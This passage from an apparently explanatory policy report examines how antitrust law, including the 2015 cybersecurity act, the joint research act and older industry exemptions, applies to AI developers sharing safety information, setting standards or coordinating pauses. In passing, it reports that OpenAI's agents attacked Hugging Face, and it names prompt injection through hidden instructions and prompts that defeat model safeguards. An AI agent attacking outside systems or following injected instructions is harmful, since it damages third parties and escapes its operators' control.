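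The 2014 statement is still in force because the agencies expressly left it in place when they withdrew the collaboration guidelines. Whether it extends to AI is less clear. It deals with information such as threat signatures and attackers' internet addresses. The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that it does not adequately cover the weaknesses that AI developers want to report to one another, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or deliberately corrupted training data. It offers even less guidance on release dates or the pace of development.

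Updating the 2014 statement could quickly close the first gap. Woodward said in September that the administration was considering whether to revise it to address AI. The statement's technical reasoning applies easily to a description of a model's flaw, but not to an agreement on when to release the model.

### The collaboration guidelines and their replacement

The 2000 collaboration guidelines were broader, since they covered joint projects in any industry. The Department and the FTC withdrew them on 11 December 2024, partly because they did not address "rapidly changing technologies such as artificial intelligence", and issued no replacement.

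The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says the resulting uncertainty hurts startups most because they cannot afford a separate legal analysis of every collaboration. In its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026), the firm asks for safe harbors that depend on the kind of collaboration and on market power. As an investor in startups, it has an interest in this design. A limit based on market power could exclude the largest developers from the safe harbor, and their models may pose the most serious risks.

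The agencies began their inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026, as Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) notes. In March, Assefi said the government wanted better guidance to make enforcement more predictable, according to MLex's *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*. The agencies were still revising the guidelines on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked its experts what the new version should address.

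Assefi had left at the end of June, and Woodward temporarily took charge of the Antitrust Division. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead it. The full Senate had not voted on him by 24 November, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by that date. They could issue federal guidance on AI safety agreements soon, but they have been considering it for nine months without result.

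### Suits that guidance cannot stop

Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security, support agency guidance as a first step but consider it insufficient because private plaintiffs and states could still sue. They point out that Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity act only 20 months after the 2014 statement because uncertainty remained. They also concede that the act may not have changed much about what was legal, and that it mainly made the law clearer.

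Guidance can still influence a private case. According to the analysis on Mondaq, courts may treat it as persuasive, but aggressive plaintiffs might sue over safety measures anyway. A company that is sued would have a better argument but would still have to defend the case.

A recent merger shows that states and consumers do not always follow the Department's lead. In June 2026, the Department closed its investigation of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery without challenging the deal. Twelve state attorneys general sued to block it the following month, as Skadden describes. They settled in September in return for commitments from the companies. A group of consumers also sued, and their case continued after the merger closed in October. Merger law differs from the law on agreements between competitors, but the division of enforcement powers is the same.

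Another case in Skadden's review suggests that plaintiffs who sue over a delay might also struggle. Michigan accused four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay the move to renewable energy. A federal district court dismissed the suit because most of the alleged harms were too indirect and the link between the conspiracy and higher energy prices was too remote. It also found too little legal support for the state's claims about lost innovation and product variety. An AI developer could make similar arguments against someone who claimed to have lost the benefits of a model that did not yet exist. A business customer that had to keep paying for an older model would have a more direct claim. A single district court dismissal does not remove the risk, and a company can spend a great deal defending a suit before it is dismissed.

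### Need for each kind of agreement

The case for a statute is weakest for exchanges of technical information. Schnabel and Crane accept that current law presumably permits some of these exchanges, and the Forum's members already share a good deal of information. An updated version of the 2014 statement could cover information about attacks on safeguards, dangerous capabilities and accidents without new legislation. An information-sharing center on AI security is also planned. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, describes it as a way for companies to exchange threat intelligence across critical industries.

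A joint response to distillation is an exception. To recognize a distiller, companies may need to compare "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts", as the Center for a New American Security, a policy institute, lists them, and some of this is information about customers. To stop the distiller, they may have to agree to block the same accounts, which resembles a group boycott. That difference may explain why the Forum's members talked about identifying distillation but not about countering it. A business review letter could reassure them about the federal government, but a customer blocked by mistake could still sue. A narrow statute would add protection from such suits.

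The case for a statute covering joint testing and research is modest, since the joint research act already limits the risk for many formal projects. Schnabel and Crane argue that contracts are often unsuitable for fast-moving research and that the act's notification procedure is therefore usually unavailable. This is plausible for a call between two researchers about a new flaw, but less convincing for tests on a competitor's unreleased model, because the owner would probably want a contract to protect its secrets anyway. Such tests also take time to plan, so the companies would have time to request a review letter.

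Whether common standards need a statute depends on what they require. With ordinary agency guidance, developers can probably agree on how to measure a dangerous capability or what to publish about it. A standard that forbids the release of certain models is riskier, because an excluded developer could sue regardless of what the agencies had said. If Congress wanted developers to adopt such standards without a government mandate, it would have to protect those developers by statute.

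Standards can also hold safety back. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Clubic reports that Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the Antitrust Division, warns that AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to deploy safety measures. A statute should therefore protect only minimum standards and leave each developer free to exceed them.

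The legal case for a statute is strongest for coordinated delay, because it carries the greatest risk of being condemned as per se illegal and agency guidance cannot remove that risk. The ancillary restraints argument helps only when the delay serves a larger project, so developers that want a binding and verifiable pause would need Congress to act.

The factual case is less developed. Meserole's testimony concerns distillation, and there is no public example of developers who agreed on the terms of a pause and then abandoned it on legal advice. Developers have taken some of these precautions separately. Anthropic at first gave only selected partners access to its Mythos model, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in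 July. None of these decisions needed an exemption. But a developer acting alone bears the full commercial cost, so separate precautions may be shorter or weaker than joint ones.

A drafter could leave most information sharing and testing to the agencies and write a statute that covers only joint action against distillation, standards that keep models off the market, and coordinated delay. This bill would be shorter than the 2026 bill but might be harder to pass, because it would consist mainly of the provisions that antitrust officials distrust most, without the information sharing that almost everyone supports.

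## The two statutes that drafters copy: cybersecurity information sharing and joint research

Most proposals for an AI safe harbor borrow from one of two federal statutes that protect technical cooperation between competitors. The 2015 cybersecurity act exempts certain exchanges of information from antitrust law. The joint research act covers larger projects, which remain subject to antitrust law but on easier terms. As worded, neither statute protects an agreement to delay a model.

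### Who may share under the 2015 cybersecurity act

The act's main operative section, the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, allows any "non-Federal entity" to share information about cyber threats with any other, or with the federal government. Non-Federal entities include companies, nonprofits, individuals, and state, tribal and local governments, but not a "foreign power" as defined in foreign intelligence surveillance law. A company is not excluded just for being foreign, so an American developer could warn a European competitor about an attack.

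The antitrust exemption uses the narrower term "private entities", which the U.S. Code's *Cybersecurity* (2024) defines to exclude government bodies unless they provide utility services such as electricity or water. The 2026 bill's exemption uses the wider term, but this should seldom matter because governments rarely compete with AI developers.

The act does not require a company to pass on a warning, and a company that shares with one competitor does not have to share with the rest. A startup therefore could not use the act to demand the information that the largest developers share with one another.

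### Indicators, defensive measures and threats

The exemption covers cyber threat indicators, defensive measures, and assistance in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information "necessary to describe or identify" one or more features of a threat. The AI examples in this table are illustrations, not decided cases.

| Feature of the threat | Possible AI example |
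|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | Repeated probing of the servers that store a model |
| A method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability | A technique that gives outsiders access to an unreleased model |
| A security vulnerability | A flaw in the software that keeps customers' data apart |
| A method of exploiting someone with legitimate access | A document with hidden instructions, which an employee unknowingly gives to an AI agent |
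| Malicious command and control | A server that sends orders to hijacked agents |
| Actual or potential harm from an incident | A description of the stolen model files |
| Any other attribute of the threat, if no law forbids disclosing it | The times at which the attacker is usually active |

The word "necessary" excludes business information. A developer can describe a flaw in an unreleased model without saying when it plans to sell the model, so the planned sale date is not part of the indicator.

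A defensive measure is an action, device, procedure or technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat when applied to an information system. A filter that recognizes an attacker's queries would be one. The act does not define "assistance", but the 2026 bill does. The definition in the U.S. Senate text includes software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources.

All three categories depend on the meaning of "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code (2020) defines it as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of that system or the information on it. (Congress moved the definition to another section in 2022.) The theft of a model easily fits this definition. So does the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, because the definition does not require a human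 attacker.

Other AI risks fall outside the definition or may do so. If a developer discovers during testing that its model can help design a pathogen, competitors with similar models would want to know, but the discovery is outside the definition because nobody has attacked a computer system. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is harder to classify. If it makes the model reveal another customer's files, it threatens confidentiality. If it makes the model explain how to produce a nerve agent, the main danger is to people, and the developer would have to argue that defeating the safeguard also damaged the integrity of the system.

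Distillation raises a further difficulty because the U.S. Code's definition excludes actions that only breach consumer terms of service or a consumer license. A distiller queries the model much as any customer might, and the developer's main objection may be that its terms of service forbid using the answers to train a competing model. The developer would have a stronger case if the distiller used fraudulent accounts, and the exclusion might not apply to a business contract. Even then, the developer would have to show a threat to the security or confidentiality of its system. The 2026 bill avoids this dispute by defining unauthorized access to include "systematic querying" designed to distill a model.

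### The exemption and its limits

A company that shares an indicator must do so for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must remove personal information that it knows to be unrelated to the threat, or use software that does so. Both the sender and the recipient must protect the information against unauthorized access. The recipient must also obey any lawful restriction the sender imposes, so a developer could require that only a competitor's security staff see the details of an attack.

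Under the act, an exchange of protected material between private entities for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". A court therefore does not apply the per se rule or the rule of reason. The exemption applies only to information or assistance meant to help deal with a threat. However, unlike the 2026 bill, the act does not require security to be the exclusive purpose, and its exemption does not expressly make companies prove their good faith.

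The exemption covers the federal antitrust statutes, the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws to the extent they are consistent with the federal ones. A separate clause overrides any state law that restricts or expressly regulates an activity the act authorizes. The 2026 bill adopts this definition of antitrust laws but has no such clause.

The act also requires courts to "promptly" dismiss any claim against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in accordance with the act. This protection extends beyond antitrust to other claims, such as a customer's claim for breach of privacy. But the dismissal provision does not mention assistance, so a developer that lent engineers to a competitor during an attack could rely on the antitrust exemption but not on the right to prompt dismissal.

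Finally, the act lists conduct that it does not permit: price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, and exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The exemption is expressly subject to this list, so it does not cover an exchange of prices, even for a security purpose. It would not cover an exchange of release dates either, since they are plainly part of future competitive planning.

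The 2026 bill copies the list but omits its last two items, customer lists and future competitive planning. This makes the exemption more useful for AI, because developers may need to compare customer accounts to identify a distiller and can hardly coordinate a release without discussing their plans. But the omissions also remove two limits that would have helped a court distinguish a security exchange from collusion, so courts would have to rely more on the bill's purpose test.

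### Government reviews of the 2015 act

The 2015 act requires the inspectors general of six departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to report jointly to Congress at least every two years. The latest report, the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*, covers 2023 and 2024.

The most favorable evidence comes from *Implementation of CISA 2015*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. It found that organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share cyber threat information before the act. The act led to automated tools for sharing both classified and unclassified information. Agencies also continued to use email, written reports, websites and meetings.

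The tools did not remove every barrier to sharing. GAO notes that inspectors general had reported several long-standing ones. According to Government Executive (2024), the joint report on 2021 and 2022 found that sharing within the government had improved but that some agencies still met obstacles.

The main unclassified tool, Automated Indicator Sharing, is a voluntary program that the Department of Homeland Security set up the year after the act passed. In September 2025, the department's inspector general found that the agency running the program had met the act's requirements. But the agency had not finished planning the program's future, according to *DHS inspector general raises concerns over CISA indicator sharing program* (Friedman, 2025). The agency replied that it had no immediate plan to discontinue the program even if the act expired (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025). The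 act was originally due to expire days later, on 30 September 2025.

*The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026), a review by the department's Office of Inspector General, was also positive, as its title indicates. It covers the department's work in 2023 and 2024.

These reviews are weak evidence for an antitrust exemption, because they mostly concern what federal agencies did. The act requires the inspectors general to assess matters such as privacy, the classification of information, the number of indicators that reached the government, and barriers between agencies. It does not require them to assess whether competitors exchanged more information directly, or whether the antitrust exemption persuaded any company to take part. The automated tools are not evidence of either effect, because a different part of the act required the government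 to build a system for receiving threat information, and Congress could have required that without changing antitrust law.

The 2015 act shows that Congress is willing to write such an exemption, but the act's reviews do not establish how much the exemption achieved. An AI statute could fill this gap at little expense by having the reviewing agency survey developers about their direct exchanges and about any that their lawyers still prevented.

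### What the joint research act guarantees

The joint research act at first covered only research ventures. The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended it to ventures that make a product or provide a service. Felstead writes that the act's original supporters blamed the threat of litigation and per se liability for holding back American technology.

The economic case for joint research applies to AI too. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, argues in a 2026 comment that a company usually cannot capture the full social benefit of a basic discovery, so it has too little reason to pay for one. A joint venture lets companies combine staff and computing power and keep more of the gains between them. The argument is particularly convincing for safety research, which largely benefits people who are not customers. Mercatus limits its argument to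 early research conducted without unnecessary restraints on later competition, and the act has a similar limit.

The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture broadly, to include activities by two or more persons for experimentation, the systematic study of observable facts, the testing of prototypes, or the collection and exchange of research information. Two developers that contract to attack each other's models and compare the results would probably qualify, as would a shared project to measure whether models deceive their users.

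A court may not treat making or performing a contract for such a venture as illegal per se. It must judge the conduct by its reasonableness, considering "all relevant factors affecting competition". This rule applies under federal antitrust law and similar state laws, and the companies do not have to notify anyone for it to apply.

The quoted phrase refers only to competition, so developers would have to defend a safety project on competitive grounds, perhaps by arguing that it yields better models or avoids duplicated work. The court may also consider competition in research itself. If all the leading developers merged their safety research into one project, a plaintiff could argue that they had stopped competing to find better safeguards.

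### Notice, damages and legal fees

A venture that also wants to limit its damages has to notify the Attorney General and the FTC. The procedure is short:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a party files the same notice with both agencies. It names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives.
2. Within 30 days of receiving the notice, one of the agencies publishes a summary in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The summary identifies the parties and gives the general area of their work.
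3. The limit on damages takes effect on publication, or after the 30 days if the agencies have not published the summary by then.
4. If the membership changes, the venture has another 90 days to file an update.

The agencies do not approve the venture, and they can still sue it. The venture cannot cite their silence in court as evidence that its conduct was lawful. The parties see the summary before publication and can withdraw their notice if they dislike what it would reveal, but they then lose the limit on damages. The rest of the filing is exempt from public records requests.

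Once the notice takes effect, a successful plaintiff recovers its actual loss, with interest and the cost of the suit, instead of treble damages. For example, a customer that proved a loss of $10 million would receive $10 million plus interest rather than $30 million. The limit also applies to suits by state attorneys general and to claims under similar state laws. It does not apply if the conduct violates an earlier antitrust order against the venture or falls outside what the notice described.

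A plaintiff that sues before the notice takes effect can still claim treble damages, so a venture that waits the full 90 days to file could remain exposed for about four months. Filing on the day of signing would reduce this to 30 days at most. A venture that makes a product must meet further conditions, including having its principal production facilities in the United States. These conditions could affect developers that jointly build a model and offer it to others for evaluations, if a court treated the model as a product and foreign data centers as production facilities.

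The joint research act also lets a winning defendant recover its legal fees if the claim was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". Ordinarily, only a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees in an antitrust case. This change may discourage the weakest suits, but it would do little to deter a customer from challenging a coordinated delay, because such a claim has a serious legal basis.

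The requirement for a written agreement is a bigger obstacle to fast-moving AI research than the notice requirement, since companies can start work before they file. Developers could reduce this problem by signing one standing agreement to collect, exchange and analyze research on model flaws. A later call between two researchers could then count as performing that contract. But the exchange would have to stay within the venture's purpose, and the companies would have to accept publication of their names and the venture's general subject.

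Publication also makes the act easier to study than the 2015 cybersecurity act. The *Federal Register* lists the members of each notified venture, so economists can compare their later prices or output with those of similar companies. Private exchanges under the 2015 act leave no such record.

### Why the joint research act does not cover a pause

The joint research act's guarantees apply only to activities that meet its definition of a joint venture, which has a long list of exclusions. An excluded activity loses the act's protection but is not automatically illegal. A court assesses it under ordinary antitrust law and may apply the per se rule.

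Some exclusions in the joint research act are conditional, so members may exchange information about costs, prices, marketing or distribution if the venture reasonably requires it. Two developers planning a joint test could therefore discuss when each model will be ready if the test schedule depends on it. The 2015 cybersecurity act is stricter on this point because it does not permit any exchange of information about future competitive planning.

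The exclusions that matter for coordinated delay are much stricter:

- Restrictions on a member's other research are excluded unless they are reasonably required to stop someone from misappropriating the venture's results or a member's proprietary information. A promise not to train larger models would usually fail this test, because its purpose is to reduce danger.
- Restrictions on marketing, distributing or providing a product are excluded, with narrow exceptions such as distributing the venture's own product among its members. A promise to postpone a release has no exception to rely on.
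- Restrictions on producing anything outside the venture are excluded as well. This could also catch a limit on training, if a court regarded training as production.

An agreement to delay a release until joint tests finish can fall outside the act, even if the delay is short. The testing qualifies as a joint venture, but the agreement to delay the release restricts distribution. The developers would have to rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine for that part, without the act's guarantee.

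A drafter who adopted Felstead's proposed exception for pauses would have to revise all three exclusions above. An exception for marketing and distribution alone would protect a delayed release but not a halt to training.

### The 2004 extension to standards organizations

In 2004, Congress extended the joint research act to organizations that develop voluntary technical standards. Courts must apply the rule of reason to such an organization, and it can limit the damages it might owe by notifying the agencies within 90 days of starting work on a standard. To qualify, it must follow procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A group of only the largest AI developers would probably have to admit other interests first.

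The extension protects standards development organizations but not the companies that take part in them, because its definition of such an organization expressly excludes the participants. A company that sends an employee to help write a standard, and is likely to benefit from it directly, remains liable for treble damages if the activity violates antitrust law. The extension also excludes agreements that set prices or divide markets.

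This arrangement suits a standard for measuring a dangerous capability. An independent organization could write the test with developers, customers and outside scientists, and each developer could decide for itself how to act on the result. A standard that barred developers from releasing models that failed the test would be riskier. The act might protect the organization while it wrote the rule, but it would not protect developers that agreed with one another to follow it.

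The same difficulty affects the scheme in which an auditor tests every developer's models and tells all of them when to stop. Felstead suggests exploring whether such an auditor could qualify as a standards organization. The act covers "conformity assessment", or checking whether something meets a standard, so an auditor that also developed the standard through an open process might be protected when it tested a model. That protection would not extend to the developers' promises to stop work after another developer's model failed, because those promises would still be the developers' own agreements.

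## What earlier industry exemptions did in practice

The 2015 cybersecurity act and the joint research act protect particular activities in any industry. Congress has also exempted whole industries and lines of trade from much of antitrust law, in two cases for more than a century. These exemptions are a poor template for an AI statute, but they have lasted long enough for economists, courts and government commissions to see who used them and whether their limits worked.

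| Statute | Who may cooperate | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| McCarran-Ferguson Act (1945) | Insurers | State law must regulate the business, and boycotts remain illegal |
| Capper-Volstead Act (1922) | Farmers who process or sell their products together | The Secretary of Agriculture may act against an association that unduly raises prices |
| Webb-Pomerene Act (1918) | Companies that export goods together | The association may not restrain trade or manipulate prices inside the United States |

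### Insurance

States had long regulated insurance on the understanding that it was not interstate commerce, so federal antitrust law did not apply to it. In *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that insurance was interstate commerce. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which created the insurance exemption (PropertyCasualty360, *Killing Antitrust Exemption Would Do More Harm Than Good, Study Concludes*, 2007).

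The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers' conduct from federal antitrust law if it is part of the "business of insurance", is regulated by state law, and does not amount to boycott, coercion or intimidation (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Antitrust exemption for healthcare insurers ends*).

Courts had to work out what these phrases meant, and the Supreme Court did not settle on a test for the "business of insurance" until 1979, 34 years after the act passed. According to Akin Gump's *Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act Signed into Law*, a court asks whether the practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether only insurance companies take part.

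The insurance exemption's condition of state regulation proved easy to meet. Courts have held that a state's general framework for regulating insurance is enough, according to an analysis on JD Supra, so a regulator need not have reviewed the agreement in question. Outside insurance, private companies carrying out a state's policy are normally immune only if the state clearly meant to displace competition and actively supervises what they do, according to the Antitrust Modernization Commission's *Report and Recommendations* (2007). When the Commission, which Congress had created to review the antitrust laws, criticized the insurance exemption, an association of insurance agents objected that the exemption was unlike baseball's "naked" one because it depended on state regulation, as ThinkAdvisor's *Scrap McCarran, Commission Urges* (2007) reports. The strength of that argument depends on how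 well states regulate insurance.

The boycott exception reached the Supreme Court in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993). A group of states had accused insurers of conspiring to cut back coverage in standard business liability policies. The Court held that insurers engage in a boycott when they refuse unrelated business to force their terms on someone, but not when they merely agree on the terms they will offer.

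This distinction matters for AI because the 2026 bill also excludes boycotts from its protection for information sharing. If several developers agreed to pause and then shared warnings about attacks only with companies that joined them, the pause itself would probably not be a boycott under the Court's reasoning, but withholding the warnings to pressure other companies to join might be. A drafter who wants a different result should define "boycott."

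### Pooled loss data and premiums

The best argument for the insurance exemption is that it lets insurers pool their data. An insurer has to set its price before it knows what its claims will cost. A company that insures fifty bakeries may go years without a fire, so it can't learn much about the risk from its own records. Combining them with other insurers' records gives it a much better estimate. Supporters told the Commission that small insurers in particular could not assess risk or compete without this information. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stripping Insurers' Antitrust Exemption is a Congressional Misdiagnosis, New Report Shows* (2009) likewise warned that repeal for health insurers could help the largest firms at the expense of smaller ones.

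The Commission answered that ordinary antitrust law already considers these benefits. A court would judge data sharing under the rule of reason, so insurers would face no greater risk than other companies that pool data. An expert quoted by the public radio station WUSF (2010) agreed that the activities the act was probably designed to protect were "likely already allowed".

But the supporters wanted to share projected losses as well as past ones. The expected cost of claims makes up much of the price of a policy, so insurers that adopt the same projection have less to compete on. For AI developers, reporting a past accident differs in a similar way from agreeing on a forecast of when each company's models will reach some capability. The forecast may help with safety planning, but it also reveals a good deal about future products.

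Estimates of the exemption's effect on premiums vary widely. Consumer groups had claimed that repeal would cut insurance costs by 20 percent. In 2009, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) examined a bill to repeal the exemption for health and medical malpractice insurers and concluded that the bill would have no significant effect on premiums, according to PropertyCasualty360's *CBO Finds No Savings From Altering Antitrust Exemption* (2009). An association of malpractice insurers said this finding refuted the 20 percent claim, according to a second PropertyCasualty360 article (2009).

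CBO's estimate deserves more weight than either side's, because CBO had no stake in the outcome and consulted both antitrust agencies, state regulators, consumer groups and private lawyers. The estimate is also a problem for the exemption's defenders, because repeal should raise costs if insurers really depend on the exemption for valuable cooperation. But it was a forecast about only two kinds of insurance, so it cannot establish that the exemption is harmless for home or car insurance.

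There was also little sign that health insurers had used the exemption to fix prices. The Source on Healthcare's *Three Things to Know About the Competitive Health Insurance Reform Act* cites Art Lerner, a former head of the FTC's health care antitrust program, as saying that health insurers do not typically share rate information with competitors. The expert quoted by WUSF knew of no illegal activity either, but called this a "Catch-22" because collusion is secret by nature.

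Congress ended the exemption for health insurance with support from both parties, after dozens of earlier bills to repeal or limit it had failed. MMIT's *McCarran-Ferguson Repeal Is Unlikely to Change Status Quo* reports that President Trump signed the repeal on 13 January 2021 and that experts expected little practical effect. The repeal also covers dental insurance but leaves the exemption in place for life, property and casualty insurance, and for some joint activities. Earlier repeal bills had taken a similar approach, with a "safe harbor" for information sharing that the Congressional Research Service's *Limiting McCarran-Ferguson's Antitrust Exemption for Health and MedMal Insurance* (2010) discusses. An AI statute could start from that narrower design and name the exchanges it protects.

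### Farm cooperatives

Congress passed the Capper-Volstead Act because individual farmers had little bargaining power. A dairy farmer whose milk will spoil cannot hold out for a better offer, and there may be only one large buyer nearby. A hundred farmers selling through one association can negotiate on more equal terms.

The U.S. Congress' *Act of February 18, 1922* (1922) allows farmers, ranchers, dairymen and fruit growers to "act together in associations" to process, handle and market their products, according to *Statutory Exemptions (Selected)*. The act requires an association to operate for its members' mutual benefit and bars it from handling more produce from outsiders, by value, than from its members. These rules keep ordinary trading companies from calling themselves cooperatives, but they do not stop a genuine cooperative from growing more powerful than its buyers.

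Congress requires the Secretary of Agriculture to serve a complaint on an association if he has reason to believe it has restrained trade so much that the price of a product is "unduly enhanced" (U.S. Code, *Monopolizing or restraining trade and unduly enhancing prices prohibited*, 2024). At a hearing at least 30 days later, the association has to show why he should not order it to stop.

This power has been little used. The Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service found that nobody requested an investigation until 1969, 47 years after the act passed. Growing criticism of cooperatives later prompted the department to enforce the provision more actively, which required it to decide when a price increase was "undue", a term the act does not define. Johnson and Jesse were still trying to work out what standard the drafters had intended in *What Is Undue Price Enhancement?* (1980),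 published 58 years after the act passed.

The choice of official probably contributed to this inactivity. The Secretary of Agriculture works closely with farmers and has good reason to want them to earn more. An overcharged buyer can also obtain only an order against future conduct from the Secretary. A milk cooperative in Maryland and Virginia argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the Secretary's power exempted it from a government antitrust suit, but the Court rejected this argument in 1960. If the Court had agreed, the main check on large cooperatives would have been a procedure that nobody asked to use for another nine years.

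Buyers have also tested the exemption's limits in suits against potato, egg and mushroom producers. One dispute was over whether it covers agreements to restrict supply. The act covers processing, preparing, handling and marketing but does not mention growing, so a plaintiff can argue that farmers who agree to plant less have no protection. In the egg litigation, buyers alleged that producers had used animal-welfare guidelines, which required more cage space for each hen, to shrink their flocks and raise prices. AI developers could face a similar accusation over a safety standard that slows releases.

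Another dispute was about membership. The act protects people engaged in production "as farmers", and if a court applies those words strictly, all the members of a group could lose their exemption because one of them only packs or distributes produce. The 2026 bill largely avoids this problem because it protects any two or more non-federal entities. It also covers agreements to delay or limit AI, which makes it harder to argue that it protects agreements about releasing a model but not about training one.

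### Export associations

The Webb-Pomerene Act lets American companies form an association for the "sole purpose" of exporting goods. Congress worried that American companies could not stand up to powerful foreign cartels and that small firms could not afford the fixed costs of selling abroad, according to *The Changing International Status of Export Cartel Exemptions* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2005).

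At first an association had to act as its members' selling agent abroad. In 1924 the FTC relaxed this requirement in a letter to silver producers. Whitney (1993), in *The Causes and Consequences of Webb-Pomerene Associations*, explains that the "Silver Letter" extended the exemption to associations that only divided export orders among their members and fixed export prices. Without any amendment by Congress, a law that might have helped small companies share an export office thus became available to companies that cooperated only on orders and prices.

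A 1967 FTC staff study found that most associations consisted of medium-sized and large firms. The economist David Larson looked at 47 associations between 1958 and 1962 and found that 32 had no small members. Levenstein and Suslow, who summarize both studies, note that users were mostly smaller under a later export exemption, passed in 1982, which has companies apply for a certificate in advance.

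The number of Webb-Pomerene associations that were cartels depends on whether one judges them by their agreements or their effects. *International Cartel Enforcement* (Evenett, Levenstein and Suslow, 2001) reports a study by Andrew Dick, which found that about 20 percent of the associations cooperated only on promotion and marketing. The other 80 percent or so fixed prices, allocated markets, or both.

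Far fewer seem to have achieved much by it. Larson classified only six of his 47 associations as active. In an earlier study of 16 associations, Dick found that export volumes rose by 15.0 percent on average and prices fell by 7.6 percent, whereas a successful cartel would reduce volumes and raise prices. He found evidence of harm to competition in only two industries. The averages suggest that many associations made exporting cheaper, even though their agreements would normally have been illegal.

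This evidence is less reassuring for AI than it seems, because most export associations faced plenty of foreign competition in world markets. The legal scholar Spencer Weber Waller, quoted by Levenstein and Suslow, argued that an export exemption lets an industry jointly exploit whatever market power it already has but does not create any. Larson found that associations were more likely to be active in concentrated industries with uniform products. A handful of companies make the most capable AI models, so an agreement among them would be more likely to affect the market than one among, say, fruit exporters.

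Members of a construction industry association told GAO that they could increase sales by as much as $2 billion a year if they could export under the antitrust exemption for Webb-Pomerene associations, but GAO could not evaluate the claim. The number of registered associations later fell from 39 in 1982 to six in 2003, no doubt partly because the newer certificates were more attractive.

*When Are Cartels Stable Contracts?* (Dick 1996) found that longer-lived associations tended to cover most of their industry and to have side agreements with foreign competitors. Associations formed mainly to fix prices were especially unstable because high prices attracted outsiders. A coordinated delay has a similar weakness because developers outside the agreement can win customers who are tired of waiting. If those developers' models are equally dangerous, the delay also loses its safety benefit.

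### The Antitrust Modernization Commission's test

By 2007 there were more than thirty statutory exemptions. The Commission held hearings on three of them, covering insurance, ocean shipping and the export certificates of 1982, and heard "no compelling justification" for any of the three.

The Commission's general objection was that exemptions are easier to pass than they should be. A few companies gain a great deal, so they lobby hard, while the cost falls on many customers who each lose too little to object. Congress therefore hears mostly from the companies. The Commission cited one estimate that antitrust immunity raised rates for small shipments by about 12 percent in states that still regulated trucking. Those states also regulated prices and entry, so the figure may not apply to an exemption without such regulation.

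The Commission advised Congress to grant an exemption only if its supporters could make a clear case on two points:

- The conduct would expose companies to antitrust liability without the exemption.
- The conduct is necessary for a specific social goal that outweighs the benefits of a free market.

The Commission said that supporters of an exemption should have to provide the evidence for it, including evidence that no less restrictive measure would work, and that Congress should consult the antitrust agencies and build a public record. If Congress still wanted an exemption, the Commission favored a narrow one with an expiry date. It preferred limits on damages, as in the joint research act, to full immunity. It also wanted courts to interpret every exemption narrowly and against the companies relying on it.

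Coordinated delay would easily satisfy the first point, unlike most exchanges of technical information. The second is harder to satisfy. Preventing a catastrophe is an important goal, but supporters would also have to show that a joint delay reduces the risk, and that separate precautions or a legal mandate could not achieve the same thing.

The Commission also rejected the argument, which AI developers often use, that an exemption is justified because it gives companies more certainty. It wrote that Congress should never grant one for that reason alone, since hundreds of thousands of American businesses manage legal risk every day. Ocean carriers had wanted to share equipment at ports to reduce congestion. One witness accepted that such agreements might well be legal but said the carriers would not attempt them without immunity. The Commission was not persuaded, and pointed out that freight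 rates had fallen most steeply as the carriers' price-setting groups lost power.

Felstead also rests his case for AI largely on legal uncertainty. On the Commission's reasoning this would not justify an exemption.

The Commission's reply, however, is weaker for AI developers than for carriers. A carrier that gives up an efficient port agreement loses money, so it has a reason to accept some legal risk. A developer that gives up a safety exchange bears only part of the loss, because much of the danger falls on the public. The developer will therefore avoid more legal risk than is good for the public, even if its lawyers assess that risk correctly. This argument supports protecting agreements whose benefits go mainly to outsiders, but not giving developers certainty about projects they would profit from anyway.

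Commissioner Burchfield agreed with the Commission that legal certainty does not justify immunity, but he wanted more programs in which the government reviews a plan in advance. He and Commissioner Garza declined to join the Commission's criticism of the 1982 export law. Garza saw no proof that the law had harmed competition, and she noted that exporters could not obtain a certificate over the Justice Department's objection.

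### Drafting faults in the older exemptions

The insurance and farm exemptions both apply to a kind of business, so a company in that business can use the exemption for purposes that Congress did not have in mind. An AI statute that protected "AI safety activities" would have the same fault, because developers could describe much of their commercial work that way. The 2026 bill is better here because it requires that the exclusive purpose of each exchange or delay be to address a listed risk.

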